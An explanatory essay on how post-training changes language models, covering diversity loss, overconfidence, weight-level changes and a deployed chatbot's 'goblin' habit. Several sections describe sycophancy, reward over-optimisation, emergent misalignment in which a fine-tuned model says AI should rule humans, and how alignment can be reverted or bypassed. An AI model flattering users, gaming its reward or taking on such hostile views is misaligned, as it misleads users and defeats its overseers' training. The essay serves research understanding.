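Post-training can also remove knowledge, which a change of style alone would not do. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the Mistral base model with the URIAL prompt gave the new name, while the fine-tuned Mistral said the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues cite larger losses from other experiments. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion weights on one set of instructions cut its score on a broad knowledge test from 42.5 to 30.3, and fine-tuning it on another set cut its score on a reasoning test from 36.9 to 2.8. These training sets were poor by current standards, and all of the losses came from supervised fine-tuning.

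The hypothesis describes the chatbots of 2023 fairly well when they answer everyday questions, but it describes current post-training poorly, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics and code uses much more computing power.

### Less varied answers

To measure the loss of variety, Tomihari fine-tuned Pythia, a small open model, on example answers and then trained it with reinforcement learning, using scores from an existing reward model. Comparing the final model only with the fine-tuned version isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning.

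Tomihari measured the entropy of the first token, −Σ *p* log *p* over all candidates, which is zero if one token is certain and highest if all are equally likely. The entropy fell with every pass through the training data. Tomihari also sampled several answers to each prompt and found that they grew closer in meaning and style. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF substantially reduced variety but helped models handle unfamiliar prompts.

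Tomihari then had both models write several answers and kept each model's highest-reward answer. The reinforcement-trained model's lead shrank as the number of answers grew. The fine-tuned model could therefore already write many of the high-scoring answers, but did so less often. The loss of variety may be acceptable to a user who wants one good reply, but it is a bigger drawback for someone who asks for twenty story ideas.

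Reinforcement learning can increase variety as well as reduce it. When Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with random rewards, its entropy rose sharply on mixed prompts and fell slightly on mathematics prompts alone. So the effect depends on the rewards and prompts as well as the algorithm.

### Greater confidence

Tomihari calls the concentration of probability on fewer tokens an increase in confidence. A model is overconfident only if its probabilities exceed its accuracy, and low entropy alone doesn't show that. For example, a model can justifiably give "Berlin" a probability of 99% as the capital of Germany.

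The formula for the optimum does give a reason to expect overconfidence. Suppose a model answers many questions that it can't tell apart in difficulty. On each, it gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% and one alternative 30%, and the favourite is right 70% of the time, so its probabilities are accurate. We now reward right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. The favourite earns 0.7 on average and the alternative 0.3. At β = 0.1, the optimal ratio between them is

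(0.7 / 0.3) × exp((0.7 − 0.3) / 0.1) ≈ 127

After post-training, the probability of the model's preferred answer rises to 99%, but that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Accuracy improves from 58% to about 70% because the model used to pick the alternative too often. However, its probabilities no longer show how uncertain it is, because the training rewarded right answers without rewarding accurate probabilities.

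Post-training can make a model's wording more cautious even as its probabilities become more concentrated. Ouyang and colleagues found that, when told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to err on the side of giving no information, whereas GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently. They also list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults. Evidence of a cautious tone is therefore not evidence against concentrated probabilities, or vice versa.

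### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with an opinion they have just stated. It became a public issue in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

RLHF could plausibly cause a model to agree with users. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives that answer a reward higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the answer's relative probability by 58. Two answers that started out equally likely would end up at 98% and 2%, so a mild preference among raters could lead the model to agree almost every time. Whether this happens depends on what raters prefer and whether the reward model learns that preference.

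*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied a related conflict, between being honest and being kind. In a typical scenario, someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The language model is told the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing a certain way.

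Researchers trained two open models on two sets of preferences. One set, from Anthropic, consists of human choices and stresses harmlessness, while the other consists of AI feedback and stresses following instructions and telling the truth. Training on Anthropic's set led both models to give less weight to being informative and more to being kind. The difference in kindness was clearer with DPO than with PPO. Since the researchers trained the same models on both sets, the results are good evidence that the choice of preference data shifts the balance between honesty and kindness.

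A system prompt can do the same without any training. When Murthy and colleagues told commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to make someone feel good and not to give informative feedback, the models chose remarks that made the speaker look kind, but put little weight on being either informative or kind. The researchers interpret this pattern, which was stronger when the models reasoned briefly before answering, as sycophancy. They have not checked whether models known to be sycophantic show the same pattern. Nobody in the cake scenario states an opinion that the model could adopt, so the experiment also provides little evidence about agreement with users' views.

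### Higher reward, worse answers

A reward model imperfectly approximates human judgement, and training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose raters compared answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model might learn to add one point per hundred words. Suppose also that real quality rises at that rate up to 200 words, then falls at the same rate. If the policy's answers grow from 100 words to 500, their reward rises from 1 to 5 while their quality drops from 1 to −1. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

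InstructGPT's reward model left room for such errors. In a test that divided the contractors into groups, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the groups they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by a new group. Contractors agreed with each other about as often, so a better model could hardly have improved much on these figures. The KL penalty was meant to limit over-optimisation, but experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that it gives only limited protection. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which reward models performed close to chance when given contrasting instructions.

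Over-optimisation is hard to measure in a chatbot because there is no exact record of what people want. Clay and colleagues used a film quotation and a mathematics problem, for which a program can check whether the model succeeded, regardless of the reward it received. They had to penalise length from the start so that a model could not get the reward by producing long text until the quotation appeared. When they rewarded closeness to the quotation, a model already fine-tuned on it produced the exact quotation less often than under an all-or-nothing reward, probably because a near miss brought almost as much reward as an exact match.

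The mathematics model that they had trained away from the right answer is a starker case. Its average reward for partial steps, which another language model judged, rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. In both cases the reward was a poor guide to success, but neither model got worse at the task, so these failures are milder than the one in the invented example.

### Old abilities or new ones

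Reasoning models improved greatly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this training mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions the base model could already produce. According to Clay and colleagues' summary, the argument is based on pass@*k*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up as *k* grew.

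Post-training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@16. In an invented example, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. After training, the model always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, so its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, although it can solve fewer of the problems.

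Other researchers disagree. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites one group that found reinforcement learning combining old skills into new ones, and another that found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. The disagreement is difficult to settle with released language models because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining contained.

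In August 2026, Clay and colleagues published the experiments on the film quotation, in which they set the starting probability themselves. They trained four models to avoid the quotation until it appeared in none of 10,000 samples. Training with an all-or-nothing reward left all four at zero. After they fine-tuned the same models to produce the quotation between 8% and 43% of the time, the same reward raised that rate to between 92% and 100%. This strongly supports one part of Yue and colleagues' view, that a model can't learn what it never samples when only complete success earns a reward.

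The other part is that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model, and Clay and colleagues claim a counterexample. Rewarding intermediate steps raised a model's success rate on the competition problem from 4% to 92%, and the solutions often combined partial steps differently from the derivation the researchers had used for fine-tuning. But 4% of 128 attempts is five successes, and at that rate the untrained model would have had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. By the pass@*k* standard, it already had the ability. The reward also helped the model a good deal by giving credit for five specific steps of a known solution. The experiment shows that detailed rewards can make a model reliably solve a problem it had rarely solved before. It remains open whether they can also make it solve a problem it could not solve at all.

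Chess allows a closer look because the legal moves are few and a program can identify the best one. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues reported training models with 5 million to 1 billion weights from scratch. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for solving a whole puzzle without a mistake. Pass@1 rose in every run, but pass@16 barely changed in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

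The researchers then tracked the probability of each move. If reinforcement learning merely sharpened the model's preferences, each new probability would be the old one raised to some power and rescaled:

π_new(*a*) ∝ π_old(*a*)^α

With α = 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. This sharpening cannot change the order of the moves. It fitted the chess models only moderately well, and the best-fitting α varied a lot between positions. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. But it also more often raised the probability of an incorrect top-ranked move while the correct move stayed outside the top three, which helps explain why pass@16 did not improve.

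Finding a move in this way goes beyond sharpening, but it is still reweighting. By the formula for checkable tasks, a correct move that starts at 4% should reach 99.9% at β = 0.1 if the model samples it during training. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as new. Both 2026 studies demonstrate a new ability if "new" means that a user would hardly ever have seen it before, but neither does if it means that the ability's starting probability was zero. The first definition matters more to chatbot users, and the second to people who want to know where the ability came from.

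Pretraining also limits how much reinforcement learning can achieve. Chess models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after the same amount of it, with a rank correlation as strong as 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a language model with 1 billion weights on mathematical text. Reinforcement learning did less to help models look ahead. The written-out continuations of two chess models, with 20 and 50 million weights, showed that their search became broader but hardly any deeper, and lines of more than five moves remained difficult.

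### Separating the stages

Llama 2 and its chat model, like other released base and chat models, differ by several stages of training, so comparing them can't show which stage produced the word "However". Researchers can attribute a change to RLHF only if they have the model from just before that stage, as in the tests of InstructGPT and Pythia. Even then, "reinforcement learning" includes a choice of prompts, a source of rewards and an algorithm, and the change could come from any of them.

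Murthy and colleagues combined two starting models, two sets of preferences and two algorithms, DPO and PPO, and tested all eight combinations throughout training. Most of the change in the balance between honesty and kindness came in the first quarter of training. The starting model had a lasting influence. The preference data changed how the models developed but did not make them converge. The algorithm usually mattered least, although the researchers trained for only one pass through the data, and the reward model for PPO had been trained partly on the same two sets of preferences. Both starting models had already been post-trained by their developers, so their lasting influence may come from earlier preference training as well as from pretraining.

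A rise in test scores can also have little to do with the reward. Earlier research found that random rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. Clay and colleagues reproduced this with 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts from real conversations, random rewards barely raised scores on one mathematics test and lowered them on another. They attribute the gain to training on a narrow set of problems, which strengthens whatever answers the model already tends to give, and Qwen's tended to be right. Without a random-reward run for comparison, one could easily credit such a gain to the reward.

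Clay and colleagues also used random rewards on varied prompts to compare three published versions of OLMo 3: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after DPO. Entropy rose in all three, but each additional stage of training delayed the rise.

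## Experiments on the weights and activations of post-trained models

Tests of a model's answers can't show whether training has removed an unwanted behaviour or only made it rare. To find out, researchers compare the model's weights before and after training, or the two versions' activations on the same text. Their experiments suggest that post-training makes many small changes throughout the network and leaves most of what the base model learned intact. Small changes can still have large effects, including on behaviour that the training wasn't meant to change.

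### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO and similar methods. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged, compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning.

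The changed weights were spread across the model, with a similar share in nearly every layer and matrix, apart from some scaling factors that hardly moved. The researchers then repeated the training from the starting model with all the other weights frozen. The new models did at least as well on average as the fully trained ones, and with DPO, 94% of their weights ended up at the same values. This shows that the frozen weights did not need to change, although the researchers knew which weights to freeze only because they had already trained the model once.

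Supervised fine-tuning on answers close to what the model would write itself also left most weights unchanged, about 91% in one case. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only 7–8% unchanged. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from the training data. The KL penalty had almost no effect (69.8% unchanged with it, 68.8% without).

These percentages depend heavily on rounding. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in this format, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by roughly 0.000003, so this takes about 26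 steps in the same direction. In their experiments, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights did not change. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small steps add up.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the earlier count for ignoring any difference below 0.00001, whatever the size of the weight. By that rule, a 5% change to a weight of 0.0001 counts as no change. With a threshold that scales with the weight, they found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, so the finding that most weights don't change reflects how small the changes are.

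But rounding doesn't explain where the visible changes fall. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, for any two of the models, about 58% of the weights changed in either were changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) instead emphasises how different such models are. It reports that the updates of two reinforcement-trained models are almost at right angles to each other, which is compatible with shared locations. If one run changes two weights by (1, 1) and another changes the same two by (1, −1), the locations are identical and the directions are at right angles. The paper also reports that most changes fall in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found an even spread.

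### Why a few weights can be enough

Some weights affect a model's answers much more than others. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measure this with the diagonal Fisher information, which for weight θᵢ is

*F*ᵢ = average of (∂ log π(*y* | *x*) / ∂θᵢ)²

over prompts and the model's own answers. It is large if a small change to the weight would alter the probabilities of those answers a lot. For reinforcement learning, they prove that the average slope *g*ᵢ used to update the weight obeys

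|*g*ᵢ| ≤ *s* √*F*ᵢ

where *s* is the typical spread of the rewards among answers to the same prompt. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the model succeeds half the time, *s* is 0.5. A weight with *F*ᵢ = 0.0001 then has an average slope of at most 0.005, whatever the reward is for.

The paper's example of a low *F* uses the text "She drank a cup of". Suppose "tea" and "coffee" each have a probability of 50%. A weight that raises both scores equally, perhaps by favouring liquids in general, does not change the probabilities, so its *F* here is 0. If increasing the weight by a small amount raised the score of "tea" and lowered the score of "coffee" by that same amount, its *F* would be 1.

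To test the idea, the researchers picked the weights with the highest values before training and froze the rest. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, training only 0.1% of them produced 85% of the improvement in mathematics from full training, and training 5% produced 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. This is better evidence than repeating a finished run with the same weights, because the researchers chose the weights without using information from the outcome. The experiment covers one small model, and the researchers note that other sets of weights might work too.

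The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. At equal performance on the new task, the versions trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their other abilities. Neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes consistently predicted how much a model forgot. The KL divergence between the old and new answers on the new task was a better predictor, explaining 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. When the classifier was trained on supervised examples chosen to keep its answers close to the original ones, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

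### Rotations and stretches

Another way to describe a change is to ask what it does to a whole matrix. Any matrix can be written as

*W* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

which amounts to a rotation, a set of stretches and a second rotation. The stretches in Σ are the singular values. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found that the main matrices of supervised models change approximately as

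*W*_new ≈ (*UQ*) (αΣ) (*VQ*)ᵀ

The number α scales all the main stretches by nearly the same factor, and *Q* rotates the input and output directions together.

The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) stretches one direction by 2 and the other by 1. With α = 1 and a rotation of 10°, the new rows are (1.97, 0.17) and (0.17, 1.03). All four entries have changed, but a single angle describes the change. Counting the changed weights can therefore give a very different impression of the same training than describing the form of the change.

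He and Cao tested the formula on a small mathematics model. When they replaced its stretches with rescaled ones from its base model, its score on school mathematics went from 85.1% to 85.6%. The score was zero when they used stretches from a differently pretrained model. It was also zero when they undid the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices. Rebuilding that side from the other side's rotation brought the score back to 84.5%, so the two rotations evidently have to match.

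They also examined three models trained with reinforcement learning, found the same pattern, and concluded that supervised and reinforcement training have "essentially identical" effects on the weights. This conclusion is too strong, because they compared each model with its pretrained version, and at least one of the three, DeepSeek-Math 7B, had gone through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Its comparison therefore measures the combined effect of both stages. The pattern may also partly reflect how small the changes are. No stretch can change by more than the largest stretch of the matrix that training adds, so any small update leaves the stretches nearly as they were.

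Zhu and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the two kinds of training work in distinct ways. In their measurements, supervised fine-tuning changed the stretches and rotated the strongest directions more, while reinforcement learning mostly avoided those directions. When they restricted reinforcement learning to different sets of weights, training only the weights most involved in the strongest directions gave the worst results, and training small weights outside that set came close to full training. This is good reason to think the difference matters in practice, even if one formula can roughly describe both kinds of change.

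### The same form, different activations

Changes of the same form can have different effects on activations. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry of LLMs*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) treated a model as a network of connections between its layers. They estimated how much removing each connection would change the model's error in predicting its own answer. They used mathematics problems that the models solved both before and after training.

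After training with PPO or GRPO, two methods that learn from the model's latest answers, the connections were generally stronger and their strengths more varied. For one Mistral model, the average strength on competition problems rose by 13% in the longest texts tested. A model trained with DPO showed no consistent rise. The researchers attribute this to DPO's fixed set of answers, but they had only one DPO model, and it came from a different starting model, so the comparison can't show whether the algorithm caused the difference. They also estimated the importance of connections from gradients rather than by removing them.

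There is no real conflict with He and Cao, because the formula describes the change as a rotation, while the activations depend on which rotation it is. Suppose a second training run rotates the example matrix by 10° in the other direction. Its rows become (1.97, −0.17) and (−0.17, 1.03), so the change has the same form as before. For the input (1, 1), the first entry of the output is 2.14 after the first run and 1.80 after the second. A unit in the next layer that computes max(0, first entry − 2) then gives 0.14 after the first run and 0 after the second.

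DeepSeek-Math 7B appears in all three studies. Mukherjee and colleagues counted 68.5% of its weights as unchanged after reinforcement learning. Its matrices fit the formula of rotations and stretches. In the longest texts tested, the average strength of its connections rose on all three sets of mathematics problems.

### What instruction tuning does to attention

The way fine-tuning changes the matrices that determine attention partly explains why a model obeys an instruction such as "reply formally". The heads that copy patterns or summarise examples don't explain this. *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA, a base model, with Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on conversations between users and ChatGPT. It used gradients to calculate how strongly each word of the prompt influenced each word of the answer, which avoids relying on attention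 weights as an explanation.

In the tuned model, the words of the instruction kept influencing the answer as it got longer. They had more influence on answers that followed the instruction than on answers that ignored it. Wu and colleagues then identified which pairs of words the attention heads tended to connect. After tuning, more heads connected other words with verbs typical of instructions, such as "write". Tuning also rotated the directions in the feed-forward layers toward the tasks that users commonly ask for.

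A modest change to *W*_Q or *W*_K could have a noticeable effect of this kind. If the word "formally" gets 4% of a head's attention and training raises its score by 1, its share becomes about 10%. SpotLight, which raises such scores without changing the weights, made models follow more instructions. These results make it likely that training improves instruction-following partly by changing attention. But Vicuna's training was supervised, so the study provides no evidence that RLHF does the same.

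Attention and training are therefore not fully separate explanations, since training partly determines how much of an instruction attention carries forward.

### Toxic components that stay in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) traces how preference training changes a single behaviour, toxic language. The experiments used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small, old model.

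They started from the fact that a feed-forward layer adds up contributions from many units:

output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …

The list *v*ᵢ, which unit *i* adds to the running total, is fixed in the weights. The number *m*ᵢ is an activation that measures how strongly the unit responds to the current text. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's activations. This gave them a direction for toxicity, and they looked for units whose *v*ᵢ pointed the same way. When translated into vocabulary, many of these lists corresponded to swear words and insults. Subtracting them from the running total made the model's text less toxic, so they contributed to the behaviour.

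The researchers then trained the model with DPO on about 24,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21. The toxic lists *v*ᵢ hardly changed, with cosine similarities to their values before training above 0.99, but the units that add them became less active. Small changes in earlier layers had shifted the running total away from the region where these units respond.

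In an invented example, a unit computes *m* = max(0, 2*a* − 1), where *a* is the first entry of the running total, and then adds *m* times a toxic list. Before training, *a* is 1, so *m* is 1. Training changes five earlier layers so that each lowers *a* by 0.1, which brings *a* to 0.5 and *m* to 0. The unit itself has not changed, but it no longer contributes to the reply.

When Lee and colleagues made a few toxic units easier to activate in the trained model, its toxicity returned to about the original level. This is strong evidence that the training had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without deleting it.

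In *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, also from 2024, Yang, Sondej and colleagues found that lower activation of the toxic units accounted for less than a third of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts in many other units, some of which actively counteracted toxicity. In both accounts the toxic components remain in the model, but in the later one the changes that bypass them are more spread out than the first study suggested. Neither result shows that a current chatbot, after several stages of training, handles every unwanted behaviour in this way.

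### Persona vectors

A broad trait such as flattery is harder to trace to particular units, but it may still have a direction in the activations. *Persona Vectors*, published in 2025 by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes an automatic way to find one. They studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights:

1. A language model receives a description of the trait and writes pairs of opposite system prompts, for example one that asks for flattery and one that asks for honest feedback. It also writes questions likely to bring out the trait.
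2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and another model checks which answers show the trait.
3. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of each group of answers and subtract one average from the other.

A persona vector is the difference between a layer's average activations for answers that show a trait and for answers that don't. If the averages are (0.8, 0.3) for flattering answers and (0.2, 0.1) for honest ones, the vector is (0.6, 0.2). Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes makes the answers more flattering, and subtracting it makes them less so. Adding or subtracting a large multiple can also damage the model's general abilities.

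The vector can also be used to measure the effects of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the models on sets of answers, some with obvious bad traits and others with mistakes in subjects such as medicine or mathematics. They measured how far each training run had moved the average activations along a persona vector. This shift correlated with how strongly the tuned model showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

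They could also predict, before training, how a set of answers would change the model, by comparing the activations of each training answer with those of the model's own answer to the same question. If the training answers lay further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own, for example, training on them tended to make the model more sycophantic. They used the difference because training on an answer the model would have given anyway changes it little.

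In another experiment, the researchers added the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removed it afterwards, which reduced the trait in the finished model. The vector already supplied the trait, so changing the weights to produce it did less to lower the training loss.

Persona vectors are useful because they connect a change in weights to a change in behaviour through a measurable change in activations. But someone has to name the trait first, and an AI judge scores how strongly an answer shows it. A correlation across training runs also doesn't guarantee that a warning about a particular dataset will be correct.

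### Narrow training, broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of task can change its behaviour in unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it wished for or what it thought of people. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should rule over humans, while the original model almost never did.

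In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a lesson on security, and training on these examples did not have this effect. The code was much the same, so the model in the original experiment seems to have learned something from the assistant's apparent willingness to harm an unsuspecting user.

In a follow-up, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, in much smaller models with as few as 500 million weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified features in GPT-4o's activations that corresponded to undesirable characters. One of these, a "toxic persona", largely controlled the behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good conduct.

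The rule for how one update affects other prompts helps explain these results. Suppose a model can produce a harmful answer about code either through weights specific to programming or through a direction for malicious characters in general. If the second route raises the probability of the training answers with a smaller change, gradient descent will use it heavily, and this will affect every other topic that depends on the same direction. The rule explains why such spread is possible, but we could not have used it to predict that training on flawed code would have this effect and training on a lesson about flawed code would not.

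The tuned GPT-4o still answered most of the selected questions acceptably, and the rate of acceptable answers varied widely between models and questions. But the experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning installs one separate behaviour at a time.

### Drift back toward the base model

Further training can easily move a fine-tuned model back toward its base model. Ji, Wang and colleagues call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They saved versions of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning and found that training a later version to behave like an earlier one was easier than the reverse. In other experiments, models with more training toward a desired behaviour lost it faster at first when trained on the opposite, and the decline slowed as they approached the base model's level. Both tendencies were stronger in larger models and in models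 with more pretraining.

They attribute this to pretraining using far more data than fine-tuning. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data and argue that further training disturbs the compression of small data sets much more than that of large ones. The theory rests on idealised assumptions, but the result is still plausible because the two sets of weights are close together. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards.

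Additional post-training can slow such changes, as it did when Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with random rewards. A thoroughly post-trained model may therefore be harder to change at first with one kind of further training, even if another kind quickly undoes its post-training. How easily a model reverts depends on the new training data.

### A removable layer?

Post-training adds some matrix Δ*W* to each weight matrix, so anyone who has both versions of the model can subtract it and recover the base model. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs fewer resources, freezes the original weights and stores Δ*W* in a separate file as the product of two small matrices. But subtracting Δ*W* removes everything the training added, including the ability to hold a conversation. The more important question is whether one can remove a single behaviour, such as caution, and keep the rest.

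In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the same decomposition into rotations and stretches to such LoRA updates (Δ*W*). The "head" of an update contains the directions with the largest stretches, and the "tail" contains the rest. Adding only the head to the base model produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while adding only the tail had very little effect. When they combined the head from one training run with the tail from another, the model behaved more like the one from the run that supplied the head.

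This is consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the updates use nearly all available directions. For example, an update with stretches of 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 uses four directions, but the first accounts for most of the change.

Models restricted to the head during training learned something but did not match full training, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problem, so the head is a weaker candidate for a removable layer than it first appears. Training only the tail brought little visible gain, but the full result did not appear without it. The head also combined the good and bad lessons of the training run. In a run that favoured quick, shallow solutions, the head alone did poorly on unfamiliar problems. LoRA freezes the original weights, so these experiments can't show that ordinary post-training would divide so neatly.

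The evidence therefore suggests that post-training makes small changes to almost the whole model, and that these work by redirecting abilities pretraining has already built. It is against the popular picture of a filter over an unchanged model, or a layer that is removable in any useful sense, because the changes run through nearly all the matrices, alter which words attention picks up, and can affect behaviour far from the training examples. It is also against the idea that training replaces the base model with a new one, since GPT-2's toxic units survived DPO and tuned models return to their old behaviour more easily than they left it.

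That judgement is safest for the models in these experiments, most of which have fewer than 15 billion weights and had limited post-training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a partial exception. It is a very large model, and Mukherjee and colleagues counted 86% of its weights as unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Companies now spend far more on post-training, and outsiders cannot compare the weights of their closed models before and after it.

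## Changes of behaviour observed in deployed chatbots

Users can't inspect a closed chatbot's weights, but they notice when its behaviour changes, and the developer sometimes publishes an explanation. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, a few lines of context or one badly chosen reward changed what a chatbot told many people. Developers could correct the context within days, but habits learned in training sometimes lasted for months.

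### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to a reward for playful writing.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" asked them to include that word. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A word can still be rare after such an increase, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

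GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time staff found where it was concentrated. The system prompt for "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, instructed the model to be an enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

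The system prompt asked for playful language, which would lead the model to write more playful metaphors, but it didn't mention goblins. OpenAI had also trained the model to adopt the Nerdy personality, using a reward signal for suitably nerdy answers. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. We would expect about half if the words had no effect on the scores. This is stronger evidence than the traffic figures because the compared answers are to the same task, although the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways.

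The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context, but the habit also spread to answers without it. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt, and both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. We would expect this if training raised the score of "goblin" by about the same amount in every context, which can happen because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose that, at some point in an answer, the word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 with the Nerdy prompt and 1 in 80,000 without it. Raising its score by 1 before the softmax multiplies both probabilities by about 2.7, so the word is still about eighty times rarer without the prompt.

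The habit also had a second route. OpenAI reuses some of the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward had made goblins more common in those answers, the examples could teach the habit again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

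Reinforcement learning therefore probably started the habit, and supervised fine-tuning helped keep it going. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was based on human preferences, so the case is evidence about reinforcement learning in general but not necessarily about RLHF.

### Remedies in training and in context

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. The change removed a system prompt from use but did not alter the model's weights. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned as rarely as everyone else did, we would expect total mentions to fall by about two thirds.

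The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. This is good evidence that the habit was in the weights, because the prompt that had first encouraged it was gone.

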